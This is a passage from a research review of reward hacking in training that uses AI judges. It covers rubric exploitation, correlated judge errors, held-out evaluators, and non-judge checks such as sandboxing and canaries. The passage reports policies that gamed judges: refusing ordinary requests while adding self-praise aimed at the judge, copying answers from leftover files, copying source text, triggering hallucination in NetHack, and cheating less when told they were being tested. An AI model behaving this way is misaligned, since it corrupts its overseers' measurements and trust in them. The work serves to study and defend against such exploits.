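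A draft about the dripping tap could benefit from all of these. It might tell the reader to shut off the water but leave out draining the pipe, when the criterion asks for both. It might say only "prepare the area" and get credit for telling the reader to shut off the water. Or it might discuss washers in general when the criterion asks for the right size.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy could simply write more text that almost met the criteria, without having to discover an odd trick like the lone colon.

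The panel rejected 15–28% of the new credits under the strong judge, but some of those credits may have been correct. The strong training judge matched human experts about as well as the panel members did, on about 3,200 medical and 3,200 science verdicts. However, the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to score well with a judge.

### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

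The strong judge applied the medical rubric fairly well, but training against it did not clearly improve the policy's answers. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it did not.

Without the rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
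|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics' weighting. About 90% of the weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer about a rash, but they can't list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add.

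The policy improved on the criteria about content, which carried more of the weight. The share of these it met, by weight, rose from 28% to 43%, while the share it met of the criteria about avoiding problems fell from 52% to 50%. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Responses that met more of the content criteria also made more false claims, but mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of the content criteria a response met.

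These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause. Training the same policy with more weight on avoiding errors would be a direct test.

The judges without a rubric also had instructions, which asked them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In effect, they were applying a different, more general rubric that penalized long answers more. No people took part in the comparison, and some patients might prefer the longer answers anyway, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

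On HealthBench questions the decline was much smaller, from 4.64 to 4.41 overall. A likely reason is that the responses grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on avoiding problems, but that can't explain the smaller decline, because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them when they gave these ratings.

### Judge errors and rubric errors

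These comparisons separate two kinds of failure. The judge misapplies the rubric if it gives credit for shutting off the water when a draft never mentions it. The rubric is incomplete if it has no criterion about harmful advice, so that a draft can meet every criterion while recommending a sealant that ruins the tap. Changing the judge but keeping the rubric exposes misapplication, and having the same judges assess drafts without the rubric exposes omissions, as long as their own assessments are sound.

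CHERRL can detect only the judge's errors. Its biased and clean scores use the same rubric, so a policy that exploited an omission in the rubric would raise both equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. A stronger judge has the same limitation, and Gupta and Joshi list separating judge errors from rubric errors among the field's open problems. They also caution that some results, including those from CHERRL and the panel study, rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

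A rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes this from incomplete coverage because a flawed criterion needs to be rewritten, whereas incomplete coverage requires adding a new one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents supplied with it reported no prevention trials and gave no such figure. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. A response that gave this answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one that said the documents didn't support any figure scored 36.

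One study tested rubrics written by 11 models on 150 questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. Another model read each rubric and tried to write a dishonest response that would score at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. This is a demanding test, since the questions were designed to invite overconfidence and a policy in training doesn't normally see the rubric. The rates also depend heavily on the model that decides what counts as dishonest. On a harder set of 45 questions, changing only that model raised the success rate for one set of responses from 33% to as much as 76%.

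The two kinds of error sometimes overlap. More than a third of the judges' mistakes in the panel study involved criteria with several parts. The judges misapplied those criteria, but the rubric's writer made the mistake easier by combining requirements. If "shut off the water and drain the pipe" were split into two criteria, the same judge could give only partial credit to a draft that does just one of them.

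## Stronger judges and evaluators kept out of training

The panel of three stronger models could reveal false gains in rubric training because no policy had trained against it. A judge or metric that the system wasn't optimized against is called a held-out evaluator. If a policy's score rises on the training judge but not on the held-out evaluator, the gain was probably exploitation, since real improvements should raise the score from any competent evaluator. Pourcel and colleagues applied the same logic when they measured the variety of ACES's puzzles in embedding spaces that the search hadn't used.

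*SeekJudge* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer programs, turns this comparison into a number:

unconfirmed gain = rise on the training judge − rise on the held-out evaluator

In that study, the evaluator was a set of fixed rules for deciding whether an agent had completed its task. Over 75 training steps with CUAJudge as the judge, the share of attempts that passed rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but by 5.1 points according to the rules, leaving 25.0 points unconfirmed. With the study's own judge, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points, leaving 4.2 unconfirmed. A third judge, OS-Themis, passed fewer attempts than the rules did throughout training, yet 2.9 points of its rise were still unconfirmed. Developers therefore need to compare how much the two scores change rather than how high they are.

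Most open-ended tasks have no such rules, so the held-out evaluator is usually another AI model, which makes mistakes of its own.

### When two judges make the same mistakes

Suppose the hardware chain's training judge accepts 50 of 100 drafts before training and 80 afterwards, and all 30 of the newly accepted drafts are bad. Suppose also that the training judge and the held-out judge each wrongly accept 10% of ordinary bad drafts. If their mistakes are unrelated, the held-out judge accepts about three of those 30 drafts both before and after training. Its total stays the same while the training judge's rises by 30, which makes the false gain easy to see.

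Now suppose their mistakes have a correlation of 0.39. With p as the error rate and c as the correlation, the chance that the held-out judge accepts a bad draft is:

- p + c(1 − p), or 45%, if the training judge wrongly accepts it
- p(1 − c), or 6%, if the training judge correctly rejects it

Training has moved 30 drafts from the 6% group to the 45% group, so the held-out judge now accepts about 12 more drafts. The developer sees a gain of 30 points on the training judge and 12 on the held-out judge, and may conclude that 12 points are real when none are. The two formulas differ by c, the correlation between the judges' errors. When both judges have the same error rate, the false gain on the held-out judge is therefore the false gain on the training judge multiplied by c.

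The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

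independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

For nine judges, this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. A training judge and one held-out judge are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

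The correlation between two models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the arithmetic above, 16% of a false gain would still show up with the least correlated pair and 60% with the most correlated, so the choice of evaluator matters a great deal. A developer can measure the correlation before training by having people label a few hundred outputs and checking how often the two judges are wrong about the same ones.

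People also disagreed about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, so some of the models' "mistakes" may have been reasonable readings. But a test with pairs of chatbot answers gave a similar result, 2.0 independent votes. The larger uncertainty is whether correlations on ordinary text apply to text that a policy has optimised. Training might exploit a quirk that only one judge has, in which case the held-out judge would catch more than the formula predicts, or it might exploit a weakness that most models share.

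### Keeping the evaluator out of decisions

A developer can also spoil a held-out evaluator by using it to decide when to stop training, which settings to choose or which checkpoint (saved version of the policy) to keep. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is best-of-n applied to policies instead of drafts. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.03 too high on average.

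Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, report a gain that is hard to interpret for this reason. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash applying the rubrics. On 81 prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, but they had picked that checkpoint using the same prompts. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, and chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.023 about a quarter of the time.

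Rao and Callison-Burch call this check inconclusive. They point out that it changed both the answers and the judge, so either change could have made the gain smaller. Their results are compatible with a gain that is entirely real and with no gain at all. They would need roughly 460 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. A small held-out test that finds no significant gain is therefore weak evidence of exploitation.

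### Checking the evaluator against people

The evaluator's scores also have to match human judgments, and agreement on a few examples can be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a set of 15 software projects. They had in effect fitted the instructions to those projects, and agreement on the full set of 54 was 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

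People also need to grade answers from late in training, because by then a policy may be writing text unlike anything in the original calibration set. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter evaluator that played no part in training. Among cases where the training reward scored the new answer above the model's earlier one, it measures the share of new answers that the evaluator labels as reward hacking. People could review a sample of the same cases. They should include some answers that both the training reward and the evaluator rate highly, since a review limited to disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

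Gupta and Joshi recommend that every training study report a trusted score alongside the training reward, for both the best and final checkpoints. They list protecting the trusted evaluator as an open problem.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best shows why a judge kept out of training needs protection. The experiment tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons at length before giving a score. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its scores were treated as true quality, as a large reward model's had been in the 2022 study of over-optimisation.

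The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training smaller Qwen3 models as judges. The non-reasoning judges, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's.

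These judges supplied the rewards for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 other requests.

Most policies trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually got the maximum score of 9 from it, but by the end of training all of them scored badly with the gold judge. A larger judge delayed the decline in gold-judge scores and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline, and neither did a penalty on KL divergence.

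Policies trained with the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table compares several training judges. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' result with gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
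| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, trained on very brief reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, trained on the gold judge's full reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's full reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one of the judges with the lowest agreement produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. The amount of reasoning mattered. The most successful version of the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, and the briefest wrote 43.

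When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the scores, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text aimed at the judge, including an invented justification for the refusal and praise for its own response. The strategy appeared consistently in the 100 or so examples they inspected. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed it and concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem. In one case, a user asked for an essay about personal habits, the policy declined to write it, and the gold judge gave the response full marks.

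The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against such text, because the researchers had seen similar attempts in preliminary experiments. They tried several changes, including rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The gold judge was a poor held-out evaluator, even though no policy trained directly against it. The training judges had learned from its scores and reasoning, so they probably learned some of its weaknesses. When a reasoning judge was trained without the gold judge's reasoning, policies found exploits that worked on the training judge but not on the gold judge. Training on the gold judge's reasoning may have made the small judges better, or just made their mistakes more like the gold judge's. The experiment can't separate these effects because it defined quality as whatever the gold judge preferred.

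### Leaderboards graded by models

The same Llama policy also did well in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The policy had not trained on the benchmark's requests, and its training judge had scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them. The policy still scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

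Another version of the policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. o3 scored 92.4% and 86.8%. The benchmark corrects these scores for style. Without that correction, the policy won more than 95% of comparisons. It won partly by attributing extra requirements to the user. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine, which favoured the policy's answer over the baseline's.

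A model can therefore climb a leaderboard if its training judge shares a weakness with the leaderboard's judge, even if its developers never trained on the questions or meant to cheat. The self-praising policy in the rubric experiments also gained on Arena-Hard while getting worse at following instructions. A high rank from a single AI judge is weak evidence that people would find a model useful, and Liu and colleagues warn against relying on one judge or one benchmark.

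The transfer had limits, since the policies that started from Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so they may share more weaknesses than unrelated models would. This exploit was also easy to spot, because anyone who read 20 of the answers would have noticed the refusals. Leaderboard operators could publish a random sample of answers and have people grade some of the highest-scoring ones. They could also use judges from several developers, although Kohli's correlations suggest this alone would not be enough.

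### Exploits that lose their effect on another judge

Other studies found that exploits worked less well on judges that the policy had not trained against. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. A judge model of the same kind scored how well each prediction matched the real reply in meaning and information. The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 if the policy reasoned before answering.

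Two people then compared 100 predictions from each model with the real replies, without knowing which was which. The untrained model's replies won 36.5% of the time, while those of the two models trained with the judge never won. The trained models' replies were far too long, repeated details from the conversation and agreed excessively. During training, policies had also offered several alternative replies at once, in parentheses.

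All the observed exploits were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used for training because of its cost and rate limits. On ordinary replies, its scores had a correlation above 0.5 with the small judge's, so two judges can agree fairly well on normal text and still have different weaknesses.

Gandhi and colleagues give no figures for how much less effective the exploits were. No policy trained against Claude Opus 4.5, so the result doesn't show how it would have performed as the training judge. It also wasn't very accurate on style and intent, where its scores had a correlation of only about 0.35 with people's.

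*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) used two held-out judges to check a model that rewrites search queries. The model's reward combined search results with a rubric based on experts' opinions. The judges came from different model families and graded the final answers without the rubric. Both preferred every version trained with the rubric. Compared with training on search results alone, adding the rubric raised their average score from 0.743 to 0.755 when the system used three search results, and from 0.753 to 0.762 when it used ten.

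These gains are small but fairly convincing, because the trained model wrote only the search query. A separate, frozen model wrote the answers, so the trained model had no direct way to address the judges. The held-out judges also had the correct answer for reference.

The study is less convincing about how independent the two judges were. Bansal and colleagues cite a steady disagreement of about 0.12, measured as the average standard deviation of the two scores for each question. But one judge gave an average of about 0.65 and the other about 0.86, and a constant gap of that size would alone produce a disagreement of about 0.11, so the figure mostly reflects one judge being stricter. Bansal and colleagues tested a single dataset and say the method needs checking in more fields. They add that a rubric's agreement with experts is not evidence that a system is safe or fair.

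### Whether a stronger judge is enough

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared judges of different sizes on grade-school maths. The judges saw each problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that started at 33% accuracy. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training.

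| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and did less damage to the policy. But size is a poor predictor across families, as two judges with 7 billion parameters ended up accepting 47% and 89% of wrong solutions. A judge's ability to tell right from wrong solutions before training was a better predictor, though the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 12 combinations of judge and policy.

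Even the best judge in the table accepted almost three times as many wrong solutions as it had before training. The policy's accuracy did not improve, but this doesn't prove the judge was at fault, because the policy also made no detectable gain in a run rewarded with the correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points when rewarded with the correct answers, while its largest average gain at any checkpoint with judges as the reward was 3.7 points.

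Wang's results support the view that stronger judges reduce exploitation, as do the lower exploitation rates that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their stronger rubric judge. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also found, in a coding experiment, that more capable judges lost less accuracy between a test before training and the last 20 steps of training. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports the view that better judges only shift exploitation from exploits that one judge accepts to exploits that many judges accept. This result is more worrying, because the exploit in that experiment also defeats the usual test for exploitation.

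The evidence conflicts less than it seems to. Wang trained for at most 250 steps and Rao and Callison-Burch for 50, while the sharp rise in the gold judge's scores came after 700 or more steps. A short run may end before a policy finds an exploit that works on strong judges. Liu and colleagues trained their policies against judges with at most 14 billion parameters and used strong models only to grade the results, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if a strong model were the training judge from the start.

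A stronger training judge still helps because it makes fewer mistakes that a policy can exploit. But a high score from a strong held-out judge is not enough to show that the gains are real, particularly after a long training run or when one judge has learned from the other.

To find out whether a stronger training judge reduces exploitation or only shifts it, people would need to grade answers throughout a long run without knowing which checkpoint or judge the answers came from. Suppose the stronger judge's average score rises by 3 points and a held-out judge's by 2.8. If people's ratings rise by 2.5, the stronger judge has reduced exploitation. If their ratings don't rise at all, the exploitation has moved to weaknesses that both judges share. Each judge's score is the same in both cases, so adding more AI judges of the same kind might not distinguish them.

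Researchers could also train five policies, each against a judge from a different developer, and have all five judges and people grade every policy. This would take five training runs and 25 sets of AI grades. It would show how much of each false gain carries over to the other judges, and whether the correlation between two judges' mistakes on ordinary text predicts that amount. If it does, developers could choose a good held-out evaluator before training begins.

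## Checks that do not rely on a judge's opinion

An independent check is a test whose result depends on neither the generator's claims nor a judge's opinion. If the hardware chain has someone follow its instructions on a dripping tap, the result depends on whether the drip stops, and a sentence about licensed plumbers doesn't affect it. The test also avoids weaknesses that two AI judges might share. However, such a check usually covers only part of what the designers want.

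### What can be checked

Running the output is the most direct check for code and anything else a machine can execute. It can catch faults that a judge misinterprets. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert scored it 1. The service kept allocating memory in a loop and never released it, so running it under heavy load would have crashed it. ACES also relied on execution when it measured a puzzle's difficulty by having a model try to solve it.

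Tests cover only the situations someone thought of, though. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) ran 873 attempted bug fixes from one coding model's training data. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the bug report described. More tests would help, but the real fix also failed 61.9% of the ones language models wrote. Running each new test on the real fix exposes these bad tests.

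Comparing an output with a known answer works for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and facts in a database, and sometimes makes the judge unnecessary. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked four judges whether documents were out of date. When the judges had a correct record of which documents had been replaced, their findings nearly matched those of a program that looked up the answer. But a correct answer shows little about how the model reached it. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), training a medical model only on its final answers raised accuracy by 9.5 points, but the model stopped basing its reasoning on evidence.

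Automated checks can count words, look for required fields or search for forbidden commands. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several checks for AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to raise a score. One rejects programs containing commands that could inspect or alter the environment they run in. Another runs each program twice on the same input and compares the results, to catch programs that exploit randomness. A third looks at running time, because a program that finishes within microseconds probably has the answer written into it.

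These rules take little compute and are unaffected by persuasive wording, but they check form, which is only loosely related to quality. *AgentTune* (2026) caps a judge's score at 0.2 if an answer has no vocabulary in common with its source documents. An invented claim that shares a few words with them would avoid the cap. Rewarding form can also change what a model writes. After the legal model in *Better Call Reward* was trained on surface features, the share of its responses that gave a recognisable final answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

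When a task can only be scored by a judge, developers can hide the generator's claims from it. ACES, for example, withheld the target skills from the model that described each puzzle. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) scores a model's searches by how likely the retrieved documents make the correct answer. The scoring step uses the question and the documents but not the model's reasoning, so hinting at answers in the reasoning does not raise the score. *TIGER* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, has another model remove promotional wording before a judge scores each idea. The verdict is still an opinion, and the rewriting model can make mistakes, but the generator has less influence over both.

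Giving a judge tools does not replace checks that are independent of its opinion. The judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) could run code, query databases and inspect files, yet misleading cues still changed their verdicts. Two of the judges were swayed more often when they investigated more.

### Inside the loop or outside it

Developers can use a check as a gate, which rejects outputs before the system selects or learns from them, or as an audit, which only measures the results. A gate prevents some exploitation, but the system then optimises against the gate as well as the judge.

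Suppose the hardware chain rejects every draft that contains the words "licensed plumber". The rule misses 5% of the drafts with the false claim because they use "qualified tradesman" instead. As before, one draft in a hundred makes the claim, and the judge ranks those drafts first. If the chain picks the best of 100 drafts, the rule cuts the chance that the winner makes the false claim from 63% to about 5%. If it picks the best of 1,000, the chance rises to 39%. Applying the same rule to the winners would find nothing, because every winner has already passed it. The chain needs a different check for the audit, such as having someone read 20 of the winning drafts.

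Google Cloud recommends rejecting programs that break its rules on code, then testing the winning programs on data that the search never used. It also advises keeping the scoring code in a file the language model can't see.

A system that uses both a pass/fail check and a judge can limit the effect of the judge's mistakes by not letting the judge overrule the check. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find security flaws, the judge can't accept a program that has failed an executable test, so its mistakes affect only the choice among programs that passed.

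### An optimiser that learned the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports on several months of running AI agents that reviewed contracts, checked compliance with company policy and rated code. An optimiser, itself a language model, rewrote an agent's instructions, retested it and kept changes that didn't lower the score. In the compliance tasks, the score had three parts. Fixed rules determined whether the agent had classified a clause correctly and quoted the right passage, and a judge decided whether its explanation matched a human reviewer's.

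The optimiser exploited the judge's preference for certain technical terms by making the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. The developers could tell this because people had labelled the defects. The agent would have seemed more than three times as good if they had relied on the judge's verdicts alone.

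In other runs, agents with access to files found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers from them. On 47 contract cases, an agent scored 100% this way, and 68.1% after the developers removed the old results and its access to files. On five other sets of cases, runs with access to the answers also scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A better judge wouldn't have helped, since the copied answers matched the key. Comparing output with an answer key is an independent check only while the generator can't see the key. Coding tasks have the same weakness. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build these tasks by copying a project's entire repository and resetting it to a point before a bug was fixed, and an agent may recover the fix from what is left. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that the tests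 check only the finished code, so passing them doesn't show whether an agent worked out the fix or looked it up.

A faulty answer key exposed the contract agents by accident. In one case, the key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest review would do that, so a perfect score meant something was wrong.

The same work includes the judge that did well on 15 software projects and much worse on the full set. Engineers rated only those 15, and a model tuned to their ratings labelled the other 39, so some of the drop may come from that model's errors rather than from fitting the judge too closely to a few examples. Rewriting the judge's scoring criteria four times did not improve agreement on the full set. Having the judge give its reasons before its score worked best, raising agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five projects.

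### Five safeguards and the evidence for them

The developers responded with a system called PROCTOR. It keeps an AI reviewer but limits what the reviewer can decide:

1. Agents run in a closed environment without old results or tools that could find them.
2. The models that diagnose failures and draft changes can't read files or apply their own changes, and they start each round without memory of earlier ones.
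3. Code checks each proposed change before the AI reviewer sees it. It rejects changes that add too many edits or examples, tell the agent to read files or run commands, or break the output format. The reviewer can't reverse a rejection.
4. Some test cases are off limits to the optimiser, and the system reads only the total score on them.
5. Each set includes a "canary", an impossible case like the one with the full stop, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

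Over about 50 rounds, the developers logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that the AI reviewer approved but that lowered the agent's score when tested, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three told the agent to use files or commands, two added too many examples, and one involved the canary. In the last, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder.

The log makes the safeguards look somewhat better than they were. The code promoted the placeholder, and a person caught it afterwards. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the code gave everything 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been. The two changes with too many examples followed the optimiser's instructions, which allowed three examples per round, while the code allowed one. It is also impossible to tell from the log how many bad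 changes got through.

The cases kept from the optimiser provide less protection than they seem to. In the largest set, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimiser could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 it couldn't. The developers take this as evidence of real improvement, but the gain on the unseen cases amounts to only two cases, and repeating a test could change the result by one. Unseen cases can reveal that a system has memorised the others, but not that it has exploited a judge that grades both groups. An AI judge graded both groups here, so both scores would have risen together if the optimiser had learned vocabulary that the judge scores highly.

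The evidence for the closed environment is much stronger, because removing the answers produced a large drop with an obvious cause. The coded checks are worth having even though the evidence for them is modest, because they require almost no computation. In one run, testing the agent used about 45 million tokens, while drafting and reviewing the change used about 15,000.

Canaries could stop working if models learn to recognise them and fail on purpose. The developers haven't seen this, but a small experiment with a different kind of trap suggests it is possible. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a test environment that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to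 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative.

### Models that copied their sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. Some judges grade these answers without a reference answer, for example by checking whether the documents support each statement. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) used GRPO and a related method to train models on measures of word overlap, which take little compute and stood in for the criteria that such judges apply. The models learned to copy from the documents. The source almost certainly supports a copied passage, so a judge would rate it as highly faithful even if it didn't answer the question.

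Nagori then tested the models on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers of yes, no or maybe, and counted only answers that a model stated itself. Accuracy averaged 0.21 for models trained with the system's own training program, compared with 0.51 before training. Guessing would score about 0.33, so the models were probably failing to answer more often than they were answering wrongly. This fits Nagori's finding that models kept their accuracy if they answered before they started copying.

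The known answers exposed the problem because they showed whether the text contained the right answer, while the judge checked only whether the documents supported the text. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

The judge's average also left out answers that received no score. RAGAS Faithfulness, a common judge-based score, returned no result for 28–41% of answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% for the original models. Suppose 65 of 100 answers score 0.95 and the other 35 get no score. The reported average is 0.95, but it would be 0.62 if the missing scores counted as zero. Developers should therefore report how many answers the judge scored.

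A penalty for bad formatting, meant to prevent gaming, made the copying worse. Nagori tested the penalty and a cleaning step, separately and together, over six matched sets of runs. The models copied at a rate of 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone. This may be partly because the penalty had a maximum. If every answer in a GRPO group receives the maximum penalty, it cancels out, and word overlap again determines which answers training reinforces.

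Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found a similar exploit when the reward was the share of sentences that a checking model classified as supported. Suppose the documents support 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 98% of those it copies from them. Increasing the share of copied sentences from 40% to 100% then raises the reward from 0.87 to 0.98, although the model's own writing is no more reliable. The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B on questions with known answers.

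| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Match with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three trained versions had a higher reward than the original model but matched fewer known answers. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer most questions and matched even fewer known answers than the version that copied freely.

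Pham and colleagues got better results by giving copied sentences no credit. A fixed rule identifies long word-for-word matches with the documents. Any other sentence gets credit only if the checking model finds that the documents support it and the question alone doesn't, which excludes empty statements such as "The song was released." Training compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence can't get credit for a good one beside it. Across four models and five sets of questions, this reduced the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training. Human annotators confirmed the drop.

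### When the coded check is wrong

An agent can exploit a coded test without fooling any judge. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from NetHack, a dungeon computer game, in which an agent trained with rewards derived from a language model had to find a character called the Oracle. A coded test recorded success when the Oracle appeared on the screen next to the agent. The agent learned to make itself hallucinate. In NetHack, hallucination makes creatures look like other, randomly chosen ones, so a nearby monster could appear as the Oracle and satisfy the test. The test would have been harder to exploit if it had used the Oracle's true position from the game's internal data.

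Known answers can be wrong too. In the contract work, a data-import error marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but this was scored as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the score but made the agent worse at the task.

A simple proxy can be easier to exploit than an AI judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task in which the true reward for an explanation can be calculated exactly. Training on one simple proxy produced near-perfect proxy scores while the true reward lagged. A model trained on a judge's reward performed about as well as one trained on the true reward.

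Developers can look for such faults before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two texts whose true reward was known, including some texts padded with irrelevant citations. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested checkers written in code for defects such as accepting a program's printed output as proof that the program works. Either method could have caught the NetHack loophole, but only if the tests had included a hallucinating agent.

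### Qualities that no program can test

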